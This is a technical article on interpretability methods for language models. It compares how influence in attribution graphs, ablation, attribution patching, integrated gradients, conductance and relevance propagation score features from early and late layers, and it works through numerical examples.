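That last step is worth checking when implementing this from the paper's pseudocode, which puts targets in the rows of the matrix and then multiplies $M$ by the column of logit weights. This gives zero for every node, because nothing in the graph comes after a logit. The weights have to multiply $M$ from the left, as in the paper's written description.

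A random walk gives another way to interpret influence. The walk starts at a logit and repeatedly steps back from the current node to one of its sources, with probability equal to that source's share. It ends when it reaches a token embedding or an error node, since neither has any inputs. A node's influence on the logit is the probability that the walk passes through that node.

### Influence in the example

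Suppose the absolute contributions to the output logit add up to 10 and those to T add up to 8. A's contributions of 0.25 to the logit and 2.0 to T become shares of 0.025 and 0.25, and B's contributions of 3.0 and 1.2 become shares of 0.3 and 0.15. Suppose also that T supplies half of the logit's input and that A supplies a tenth of B's input.

| Share of the target's input | From A | From B | From T | From everything else |
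|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output logit | 0.025 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Feature T | 0.25 | 0.15 | – | 0.6 |
| Feature B | 0.10 | – | – | 0.9 |

If nothing in the last column depends on A or B, their influences on the logit are

$$\text{B: } 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.375$$

$$\text{A: } 0.025 + 0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.375 \times 0.10 = 0.1875$$

The final term for A uses B's whole influence, because a tenth of whatever B does, by any path, goes back to A.

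A's score is a twelfth of B's by direct contribution but half of B's by influence. Two thirds of A's influence comes from its edge into T, which direct logit attribution doesn't include.

The influences of A and B overlap because paths that run from A through B, which have a combined strength of 0.0375, count towards both. The two influences add up to 0.5625, but only 0.525 of the logit's input passes through at least one of the two features. So influence is not conserved over all the features in a graph.

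The influences on a logit of all the token embeddings and error nodes, where paths begin, add up to 1 because every backward walk has to end at one of them. In the example, where the tracing stops at A and at "everything else", A's influence of 0.1875 and the remaining 0.8125 add up to 1.

### A unit that all layers share

Dividing by the sum of a target's inputs removes the target's arbitrary scale. If we triple T's encoder vector, A's contribution rises from 2 to 6, but the sum rises from 8 to 24, so A's share stays at 0.25. What T writes doesn't change, so its share of the logit's input doesn't change either. Rescaling features in the graph therefore doesn't change any feature's influence.

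The normalization denominator in front of T also cancels, because it divides every contribution to T. An attention head's denominator doesn't cancel, because it divides only the contributions that pass through that head. The resulting score is the fraction of the logit's input that the graph traces through a feature. It is a pure number, so it has the same unit for a feature in layer 3 as for one in layer 20.

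The growth of the residual stream still affects the shares, as it should. B's write is three times as long as A's, so B supplies more of a target's input when both writes align equally well with what the target reads. Some methods remove this difference too. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scores each source's relevance to a target and reports that the typical size of the scores can differ between the sources' layers, so it divides each score by the average magnitude in the source's layer.

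Dividing a feature's contribution by its layer's average measures how much the feature stands out within that layer. Suppose the average absolute contribution to the logit is 0.05 for features in layer 3 and 1.0 for features in layer 20. If A is in layer 3 and contributes 0.25, it scores 5. If B is in layer 20 and contributes 3, it scores 3. A has the higher score, but B directly contributes twelve times as much to the logit. Scaling each target's inputs to sum to one preserves that ratio.

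The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so influence leaves out any effect a feature has by changing them. On the prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Low influence can therefore mean that a feature does little or that it works through attention patterns.

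### What the absolute values hide

The scaling uses absolute values because signed shares would often be unusable. If a target receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is 1, and dividing by that gives shares of 500% and −400%. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives shares of 56% and 44%, but these no longer show that the two sources oppose each other.

This is a serious problem when a later feature erases an earlier write. Suppose A activates an MLP feature E, which contributes −0.225 to the logit and so cancels nine-tenths of A's direct contribution of 0.25. A's real effect by these two routes is then 0.025. But if A supplies all of E's input, the path through E adds 0.0225 to the 0.025 of influence from A's direct edge, so A's influence by these two routes rises by 90% to 0.0475.

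Since early writes are more exposed to erasure, this error could make A look too important next to B.

The final score also loses its sign. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed contribution, but the procedure it cites removes the signs in the first step. A feature with high influence may be the one that most supports the model's answer or the one that most opposes it.

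Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative contributions to zero before dividing. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for image models, keeping only positive edges when it passes importance back from the logit. In the example, E would drop out and A would keep its direct share, which is still ten times too high. The method also ignores a feature that helps the answer by suppressing something that would have hurt it, because both edges on that path are negative.

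*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) rejects both absolute values and positive parts. It argues that signed contributions along different paths add up, even when the paths share edges, so they don't need to be made positive first. This is true for a linear system and leads to signed total effects, but the target's scale must then be removed another way. The paper also notes that interventions are not linear, because the remaining components change when one is missing.

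### A share of the input is not a share of the effect

Even without negative contributions, a source's share of a target's input can be a poor guide to the effect of removing that source. The earlier target has a bias of −3 and receives two contributions of 2, so each source has a share of one half, but switching off either one turns the target off completely.

The mismatch can be much larger when a target is barely on. Suppose T receives positive contributions totaling 51 and negative ones totaling 50, for a pre-activation of 1, and one small source supplies 1 of the 51. That source's share of T's input is 1/101, or about 1%. If T supplies half of the logit's input, the source's influence through T is about 0.005. But removing the source would turn T off, and the logit would lose T's entire contribution.

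The normalization doesn't account for T being close to switching off. A target always passes back to its sources exactly as much influence as it receives through its outgoing edges, and those edges depend on both its activation and its decoder vector. A feature with a low activation and a long decoder vector can therefore pass back a lot of influence. Weak activation has no simple correction, because the scale of an activation is arbitrary.

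Despite these problems, influence, the multi-step score, outperformed activation and direct contribution when Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the 18-layer model.

### Error nodes and early features

Targets also receive input from error nodes, and influence that reaches an error node stops there. But in the language model, the missing part of an MLP's output that an error node represents also has causes, and A may well be one of them.

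This reduces the scores of early features most, because their influence has to pass through more targets and loses some at each one. Suppose error nodes supply 15% of the input to the logit, to T and to B, as part of "everything else". If we remove them and rescale the remaining inputs to sum to 1, the influences change as follows:

| Influence on the logit | Feature A | Feature B | A as a fraction of B |
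|---|---|---|---|
| With error nodes | 0.188 | 0.375 | 50% |
| Without error nodes | 0.256 | 0.457 | 56% |

The second row isn't necessarily more accurate. Its values are correct only if the untraced input comes from the same sources as the traced input, in the same proportions, and there's no evidence that it does.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. The completeness score is the fraction of input that comes from features and embeddings, averaged over all targets and weighted by each target's influence. The replacement score is the fraction of the logit's input that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node, so it equals the total influence of the token embeddings. They give both for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone":

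| 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, so an average step loses 20% of the influence in one graph and 22% in the other. The large difference in replacement scores comes from the number of steps.

We can check this with the backward walk, which can hit an error node at most once. The probability that it does so is 1 minus the replacement score, and it must also equal the average number of steps times the average loss per step. That gives 0.39/0.20, or about 2.0 steps, for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.63/0.22, or about 2.9, for the per-layer ones. (These averages include walks that an error node cut short.)

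In a per-layer graph, then, nearly two-thirds of the influence on this prompt goes to error nodes before it reaches the input. The features closest to the input lose the most influence. Ameisen and colleagues also found, over a larger set of prompts, that switching to a cross-layer transcoder improved the two scores more than anything else they tried, while adding more features had diminishing returns.

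Error nodes can block tracing completely on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see the refusal features near the output but could not trace what had activated them. Early features would have had low influence scores on that prompt regardless of what they did in the model.

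### Amplification chains

On the earlier "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt, the cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3, partly by collapsing the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute such chains to dilution, which forces the model to keep amplifying any information it still needs. Each per-layer transcoder models only its own MLP, so it learns its own feature for the amplified information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same duplication for any set of features trained one layer at a time. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the whole process with a single early feature that writes to many layers.

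Scaling each feature's inputs to sum to one shifts influence between layers. Suppose each feature in an amplification chain gets 70% of its input from the previous one and the rest from elsewhere. The feature six steps before the end of the chain then receives $0.7^6$, or 12%, of the last feature's influence through the chain. In a cross-layer graph, one early feature could supply the same information directly to the logit and receive nearly all the credit.

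A layer-3 feature can therefore score far below a layer-20 feature in one graph and above it in another, even though both graphs use the same language model and prompt. If A were a cross-layer feature that wrote to every layer from 3 to 20, its edges into T and the logit would include all that amplification.

Neither the per-layer graph nor the cross-layer graph is clearly right. Long chains are fragile because if the transcoder in one layer lacks the relevant feature, the path breaks and everything before it loses influence. But a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps that the model really takes. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the model does work that way, the cross-layer graph attributes to layer 1 what several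 later layers did.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A LessWrong post cited in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the way researchers train cross-layer transcoders encourages unfaithful circuits.

Testing how well the transcoders replace the MLPs may not settle the matter, because two sets of features can reproduce a model's outputs about equally well and still divide the credit between layers differently. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) substituted both kinds of transcoder into the image model ViT-B/32 and found that they performed very similarly.

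One partial remedy is to treat a chain as a single unit. Ameisen and colleagues merge related features into a "supernode". To calculate the shares that enter it, they weight each member by the fraction of its input that comes from outside the group. In an amplification chain, the first member gets most of its input from outside and the others get most of theirs from each other, so the first member largely determines the supernode's input shares. Adding up the members' influences doesn't work, because a path that runs through all seven Copenhagen features would count seven times. They group the features by hand, since none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

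### Pruning by influence

A raw attribution graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt, so the main practical use of influence is to decide what to leave out. Ameisen and colleagues prune in two passes. They first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for 80% of the summed influence of all nodes. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges up to 98% of the total. (A logit has no influence on itself, so its probability takes that place.)

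Using the influences from the example, A's edge into T would score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and its direct edge to the logit would score 0.025. A pruned graph is therefore more likely to show A acting through T than directly on the logit.

The defaults usually remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 edges. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they set them by hand to get graphs that people can read. They also published four versions of the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which continues with "SG". For these completeness scores, the pruned nodes count as errors:

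| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

An 80% threshold applies to a sum that counts every path once for each node on it, so the graph doesn't necessarily keep 80% of the logit's input. Ameisen and colleagues describe the percentages as only a very rough guide to how much influence pruning removes.

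Features from all layers are ranked together, so anything that lowers the influence of early features also makes them more likely to be pruned. A layer-3 feature missing from a pruned per-layer graph may be unimportant, or error nodes and long chains may have lowered its influence below the cutoff.

Influence should also come from the graph before pruning, because the second pass rescales each target's remaining inputs to sum to 1, which changes their shares. If pruning left only A, B, T and the logit in the example, A would be the only source at the start of any path, and its influence would rise from 0.1875 to 1.

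### Thresholds and tools in recent studies

Most recent work relies on *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library that builds attribution graphs. Version 0.5.0 uses the 80% and 98% thresholds by default. It includes enough of the most likely next tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to 10 tokens, and traces at most 7,500 features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, passes the trained transcoders to *circuit-tracer* for attribution and pruning.

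The limit of 7,500 matters for early features because the program has to choose which features to trace before it knows their full influence. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, recalculate the influences periodically as the graph grows. In the example, A's estimate would be 0.025 when only the logit's inputs are known, 0.15 after the program traces T, and 0.1875 after it traces B. An early feature that acts through many intermediate features can rise in the ranking only after the program traces those features.

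Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. In one task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". They measured what proportion of the total influence between the prompt and the logits passes through features for the planned word. This proportion tended to be higher when models correctly chose "an" than when they didn't.

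The proportion was never large, though. Hanna and Ameisen think much of the influence comes from features that promote articles in general, raising both "a" and "an". Measuring influence on any single logit has this limitation, because a feature can supply much of a logit's input without affecting which token scores highest. Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average logit direction from each target, which removes contributions that raise all tokens equally but not those that raise both articles. *circuit-tracer* also accepts other directions as targets, so one could trace the difference between the "an" and "a" logits.

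*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye et al., 2026) keeps nodes up to 80% and edges up to 95%, but prunes at 50% for one figure comparing French, English and German. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* selects features up to 95% of cumulative influence, then groups them into 30 to 50 supernodes. It reports Neuronpedia's completeness and replacement scores (Neuronpedia is a website that hosts attribution graphs). Only grouped features count toward those scores, so they aren't comparable with scores for a whole graph.

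*DifFRACT* applies the same influence formula to diffusion models, with a chosen feature as the target instead of a logit. It first merges the nodes for different positions, which leaves about 1,000 nodes and 100,000 edges. It then prunes the nodes, followed by the edges.

Other methods prune without scaling the inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues extend paths backward from a target one step at a time and keep only the $N$ strongest at each length. This can miss a feature that acts through many weak paths, even if their sum is large. Yang and colleagues drop every edge whose absolute contribution is below a fixed cutoff, so the result depends on each target's arbitrary scale. For example, a cutoff of 1.5 would drop B's edge into T at its original value of 1.2, but would keep it if tripling T's encoder vector had raised that value to 3.6.

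When researchers compare an early feature with a late one, the choice of transcoders probably matters more than the exact threshold. *circuit-tracer* lists both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, so researchers can compute the influence of comparable features on the same prompt with each kind. For most of the other models it lists, including Qwen-3 and Gemma 3, it offers only per-layer transcoders, which tend to produce longer paths and give early features lower scores.

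## Can features in every layer be scored by their effect on the output?

Influence gives features in all layers a common unit, but it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and it can differ greatly from the effect of removing the feature. An alternative is to score each feature by how removing it changes the output. If removing feature A lowers a logit by 2.3 and removing feature B lowers it by 4.0, B matters more to that logit, whichever layers they are in. This score reflects the growth of the residual stream and the paths through later features, and it doesn't depend on the features' arbitrary scales.

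Directly measuring each feature's effect on the output takes one run of the model per feature, which is slow when thousands of features are active on a prompt. Researchers therefore often estimate the effect from derivatives or from scores passed backward through the model.

### Which output to measure

The output is usually a logit, a difference between two logits, or the loss, which for one prediction is the negative log probability of the correct token. The choice can change how features rank. Suppose that removing feature B lowers the correct token's logit by 4.0 and a rival token's logit by 3.9, while removing feature A lowers only the correct token's logit, by 2.3. B has the larger effect on the correct token's logit, but A has the larger effect on the difference between the two logits, 2.3 compared with 0.1.

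*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) scores features by their effect on a difference in log probability, for example between "are" and "is" after "The teacher". This difference equals the difference between the two logits, because the log-softmax subtracts the same number from both.

The loss is closest to what the model was trained on, but it hardly responds to small changes when the model is confident. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 99.9%. If removing B lowers its logit by 4.0 and leaves the other logits alone, the probability falls to 94.8% and the loss rises by 0.052. The derivative of the loss predicts a rise of only 0.004.

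*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) measures effects only as far as the logit, partly for this reason. As a result, a component gets no credit for suppressing rival tokens. Using a logit difference gives it credit for suppressing one rival but not the others.

### Ablation and the choice of baseline

Let $m$ be the output and $a_s$ the activation of feature $s$. Ablation replaces the activation with a baseline value $a'_s$ and runs the rest of the model:

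$$E_s = m(a_s) - m(a'_s)$$

A positive score means the feature raises the output. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.) The baseline can be zero, the feature's average activation, or its activation on a second prompt, as in activation patching.

Using a second prompt limits the score to what makes the model treat the two prompts differently. If the prompts are "The teacher" and "The teachers", a feature for schools may have the same activation on both. Patching it then has no effect, even if removing it would make the prediction worse.

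A and B therefore need the same kind of baseline. Suppose A's activation falls from 10 on the first prompt to 8 on the second, and B's falls from 2 to 0. If the effects are proportional to the change in activation, patching A lowers the logit by 0.46 instead of 2.3, but patching B still lowers it by 4.0.

Ablation effects are not conserved. For the earlier target with a bias of −3 and two contributions of 2, the effects add up to twice the target's activation.

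### Activation change times gradient

Attribution patching replaces the separate run for each feature with a derivative:

$$\hat E_s = (a_s - a'_s)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_s}$$

Computing this score takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and a single backward pass for all the features. With a baseline of zero, it takes only one forward pass, and the score is the activation times the gradient. Like direct contribution, the score doesn't change when the feature is rescaled, but it includes every path from the feature to the output.

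To apply this to A and B, we need the signs of T's other inputs. T receives 2.0 from A and 1.2 from B. Suppose the rest consists of +3.8 and −1.0, and T has no bias or threshold. The absolute values add up to 8, as before, but T's activation is 2.0 + 1.2 + 3.8 − 1.0 = 6.0. T contributes 5.0 to the logit, so each unit of its activation is worth 5/6 of a logit. With the normalization and attention frozen, and A still supplying a tenth of B's net input, the signed total effects are

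$$\text{B: } 3.0 + 1.2 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 4.0$$

$$\text{A: } 0.25 + 2.0 \times \tfrac{5}{6} + 0.10 \times 4.0 \approx 2.32$$

The absolute contributions to the logit add up to 10, so multiplying influence by 10 puts it in logits too:

| Score, in logits | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Influence × 10 | 1.875 | 3.75 |
| Signed total effect | 2.32 | 4.0 |

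Influence is lower because it divides A's contribution to T by 8, the sum of the absolute inputs, instead of by 6. The gap is small here, but it would be large if a later feature erased what an earlier one wrote, because influence counts the cancellation as extra importance.

In this example, ablation gives the same numbers as the gradient, because T stays on throughout and everything else is linear. But suppose T is a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 4. Removing A lowers T's pre-activation by 2.0 directly and by another 0.12 through B, to 3.88. T switches off and the logit falls by 5.55, while the gradient score stays at 2.32.

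The gradient score can also be far too high. In the earlier example, the target T was barely on because it received +51 and −50. If T still adds 5.0 to the logit, a source that contributes 20 of the 51 gets a gradient score of 100 logits, even though removing it can't lower the logit by more than the 5.0 that T adds. The small source that contributes 1 gets 5.0, which is correct, whereas its influence through T, multiplied by 10, was only about 0.05.

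Tests of attribution patching have had mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with activation patching on the connections between components and found a weak relationship, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so the true effects tended to be about half the estimates. For one outlying connection, the output changed less and less as the activation was moved gradually towards its value on the other prompt, so the slope at the start overestimated the full effect.

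Marks and colleagues found that the estimates for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M were accurate except in the first MLP and the early layers of the residual stream, where they were too low. An error that affects only early layers changes the comparison between A and B even when the ranking within each layer is right.

### Integrated gradients

A derivative at one point can miss what happens further along the way to the baseline. Integrated gradients average the derivative over $N$ points between the two activations:

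$$\hat E_s = (a_s - a'_s)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_s}\bigg|_{a'_s + \frac{k}{N}(a_s - a'_s)}$$

Marks and colleagues use this method with $N = 10$ because it is much more accurate in the early layers. Their printed formula leaves out the factor $1/N$, so it would make every score ten times too large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which follows their approach, correctly describes the method as an average. Features that depend on one another can't be scored in the same run, so the extra computation grows with both $N$ and the depth of the model.

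Integrated gradients are conserved if all the features in a layer move to their baselines together. Their scores then add up to the effect of replacing them all, but a single score may differ from the effect of ablating that feature alone. If one feature moves while the rest of its layer stays fixed, its score is the average slope times the distance it moves, which equals its ablation effect apart from numerical error. Scores computed this way fail to add up for the same reason that ablation effects do.

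The target with a bias of −3 shows the difference. When its two sources grow from 0 to 2 together, the pre-activation grows from −3 to 1, and the target is on only for the last quarter of the way. Each source then gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the scores add up to the activation of 1:

| Score for the target's activation | Each source | Both sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one source at a time | 1 | 2 |
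| Activation × gradient | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, sources moved together | 0.5 | 1 |

The gradient scores also add up to 1 if we count the bias as a part with a score of −3. This works for any network of linear layers and ReLUs, so activation times gradient is conserved in a transcoder model with frozen normalization and attention if we include the biases and error nodes.

Too few points can make the average badly wrong. For example, the source that contributes 20 to a barely active T switches T on only in the last twentieth of its growth from 0 to 20. The ten points in the formula stop at nine-tenths of the way, so they would give a score of 0 instead of 5.0. A jump at a JumpReLU threshold is worse, because the derivative misses it no matter how many points one uses.

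### Layer conductance

Integrated gradients originally attributed a prediction to a network's inputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended them to hidden units with a score called conductance. Computing conductance involves moving the whole input from a baseline to its actual value, such as from a black image to a photograph or from zero embeddings to real ones. The network determines how each hidden unit's activation changes as the input moves.

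The original formula adds up a hidden unit's effect separately for every input. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) used the chain rule to show that it simplifies to

$$C_s = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_s}\,\frac{d a_s}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is how far the input has moved. For each small step, one multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the output's current sensitivity to that unit, then adds up the results.

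Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that doubles its input and then caps the result at 1. (The paper writes the cap as a maximum, but the example works only with a minimum.) For an input of 1, the doubled value is 2, which is above the cap, so the gradient is zero and activation times gradient gives the hidden unit a score of 0. Conductance gives it a score of 1 because it includes the output's rise from 0 to 1 before the cap took effect.

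The conductances of any single hidden layer add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. The total is therefore the same for every layer, which makes conductance attractive for comparing layers. It doesn't follow that conductance is better at predicting the effect of removing one unit. On 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how well several scores correlated with the effect of removing filters from an image classifier:

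| Score | Correlation with ablation |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence (average gradient without activation) | 0.49 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient, so the test favours activation times gradient. That's true, but it isn't a flaw if one wants to know the effect of a single removal. In a different test, they used each score to choose a few filters for telling image classes apart, and conductance did better.

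Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once from a handwritten-digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for gradient times change in activation. The total for a whole layer matches the change in output exactly, but that didn't make the total for a tenth of the layer any more accurate.

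In language models, a zero baseline can also make the integral harder to compute accurately. A normalization layer gives almost the same output for an embedding and for a tenth of that embedding, so much of the change in the first sublayers can happen while the input is still close to zero. A coarse numerical integral may miss part of that change, and the layer totals may then disagree in practice.

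### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it backward, dividing each part's score among its inputs. In the form used by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, the relevance of an activation is

$$R_s = a_s\,\rho_s$$

where $\rho_s$ is a coefficient that takes the place of the gradient. An ordinary backward pass computes it, with special rules for the parts of a transformer where the gradient would break conservation:

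| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| GELU or SiLU (smooth relatives of the ReLU) | Use output ÷ input as a constant factor |
| Multiplication of two signals | Halve the gradient |

The rule for GELU matters because GELU's slope differs from its ratio of output to input. At an input of 1, the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so input times gradient gives the input a score 29% higher than the output. The rule for multiplication prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 3 by 4, input times gradient gives each factor a score of 12, or 24 in total. Halving these scores gives each factor 6, so they sum to the product, 12.

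An active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an output-to-input ratio of 1, so relevance propagation has nothing to correct. In a transcoder model with frozen normalization and attention, it therefore gives the same scores as activation times gradient, 2.32 for A and 4.0 for B. The two methods differ when the backward pass runs through the language model's own MLPs and attention layers.

The relevance scores have an implicit baseline of zero, and they are conserved if the biases count as parts. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues estimate patching effects by multiplying the coefficient $\rho_s$ by the difference in $a_s$ between two prompts, which gives $(a_s - a'_s)\,\rho_s$. These scores may not add up to the true difference in output, because the coefficients come from only one prompt.

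They compared these estimates with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to identify who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, relevance propagation's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Relevance propagation also did better in seven other models, with the largest gains for the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

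Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 didn't improve attribution patching, so most of the gain probably comes from the rules for attention and the MLPs. Model depth may explain why Marks and colleagues found ordinary gradients mostly accurate, since Pythia-70M has six layers and GPT-2 Large has 36. But a correlation can be high even when the scores in early layers are all too small, if a few large effects in late layers dominate it.

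Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that relevance propagation was about as faithful as integrated gradients for finding circuits of autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, while using only as much compute as ordinary attribution patching.

### Target propagation on 1,024 attention heads

Jantsch and colleagues try to include the effects of redirected attention, which frozen attention weights leave out. Their method carries the logit direction backward through the model to produce an "effective target" at every layer and token position. A write's score is its dot product with the effective target at its layer and position.

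At each attention head, the method combines paths through the values, which carry content, and through the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. By default, it gives half the weight to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. It also splits the weight equally between the two factors of each gated MLP, much like the halving rule.

In a test on individual heads and neurons, the scores worked best with only about 20% of the weight on the content paths and the rest on the paths that control attention and gating. Methods that freeze attention may therefore be leaving out a good deal. (For scoring input tokens, the best setting gave the content paths 50% to 70%.)

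Jantsch and colleagues then scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results with exact activation patching on 200 prompts:

| Agreement with activation patching | Result |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |
| Rank correlation, heads with a clear causal effect | 0.905 |
| Overlap between the two lists of the top 20 heads | 70% |

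They attribute the low rank correlation of 0.39 to about 900 of the heads having almost no effect. Tiny errors can change the order of those heads, and a rank correlation counts a swap between two of them the same as any other swap.

That is plausible, and it fits the much higher Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the heads with large effects. But the 0.905 figure covers only heads that patching had already identified as effective, so it can't reveal heads that the method wrongly scores highly. Six of the method's top 20 heads were not in patching's top 20. The ranking is useful for finding candidates, but the order of two low-scoring features means very little.

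The method doesn't fully conserve the score either. Its rule for the softmax in attention comes from AttnLRP, an earlier form of relevance propagation, and Jantsch and colleagues describe it as stable but not conservative. They found that about 2.3% of the score disappears in each layer. At the input, the total differs from the target logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size, which matches losing 2.3% of the logit in each of 32 layers.

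This loss is a serious problem for comparing layers. If every layer lost the same amount, the scores would add up to about 75% of the logit at layer 20 but only 36% at layer 3. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller, because the late layers lose more than the early ones. Input times gradient did worse, with an error of 1.01. We would expect an error of about 1 if the scores added up to nearly zero, as they tend to do when the normalization isn't frozen.

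### When layer totals agree

A layer's scores can add up to the whole output only if the scored parts include everything that passes through the model at that depth. Such a set of parts is a complete cut. The residual stream after a given layer is a complete cut if it includes every token position, since later attention heads can read from all of them.

Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream can preserve this property. Marks and colleagues write the stream as

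$$x = \sum_i a_i\,d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

with the active features, the decoder bias $b$ and the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. Without the last two terms, the cut is incomplete. The errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in their autoencoders. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. That makes sense, because everything has to pass through the stream, but an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it.

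The transcoder features of one layer cover only what that layer's MLP adds to the residual stream. In layer 3, for example, the embedding, the outputs of earlier layers and the layer's own attention output also continue along the stream without passing through the MLP. The scores of all the layer-3 transcoder features therefore add up to that MLP's effect on the output. The total for layer 20 can be much larger or smaller, and neither total has to equal the logit.

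In a cross-layer transcoder, a layer-3 feature can also write directly to layer 25, so part of its effect bypasses the residual stream at layer 20. A complete cut through the model at layer 20 therefore has to include these later writes as separate parts.

Even with complete cuts, some methods can give different totals at different layers. Integrated gradients gives equal totals when the baseline is a second prompt, because replacing the whole stream at any layer produces the second prompt's output. With a baseline of zero, the totals generally differ, because setting the stream to zero after layer 3 leaves more layers to produce an output from their biases than setting it to zero after layer 20 does. Conductance avoids this problem because its baseline is an input to the whole model.

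### Why the scores of A and B don't add up

Suppose the logit in the example is 10, with no later biases to account for. We can divide it up at either layer:

| Complete cut | Feature | Rest of the stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | A: 2.32 | 7.68 | 10 |
| After layer 20 | B: 4.00 | 6.00 | 10 |

A's score of 2.32 and B's score of 4.0 are both in logits, so we can compare them. But we can't add them to get the joint effect of A and B. A supplies a tenth of B's input, so the 0.40 logits that A contributes through B are counted in both scores. The scores sum to 6.32, but removing both features lowers the logit by 5.92.

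Adding two features' scores is meaningful only if both features are parts of the same cut. After layer 20, A's original write is still in the stream. It contributes 0.25 directly and 1.67 through T, for a total of 1.92, while the effect A had through B is now counted in B's score. A's write then scores 1.92, B's write 4.00 and everything else 4.08, which add up to 10. The scores for A and B add up to 5.92, which is their correct joint effect.

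So A has two valid scores. The model would lose 2.32 without feature A, and A's write still contributes 1.92 after layer 20, once B has read it. For comparing the importance of early and late features, 2.32 is the better choice because A causes all of that effect. Adding up scores over all layers has the same flaw on a larger scale, because information that passes through ten features in a row is counted ten times.

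### Global and per-layer normalization

Researchers often convert output scores to percentages, and whether the scores remain comparable across layers depends on the divisor. In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) do this for attention heads in models that reason about images and text. They multiply each head's output by a gate set to 1 and take the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. The absolute value of this derivative is the importance $I^{(l,h)}$ of head $h$ in layer $l$. Since the gate scales the whole output, this equals the absolute value of activation times gradient.

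They offer two ways to normalize it, per layer and globally:

$$\tilde I^{(l,h)}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{h'} I^{(l,h')}}, \qquad \tilde I^{(l,h)}_{\text{global}} = \frac{I^{(l,h)}}{\sum_{l'}\sum_{h'} I^{(l',h')}}$$

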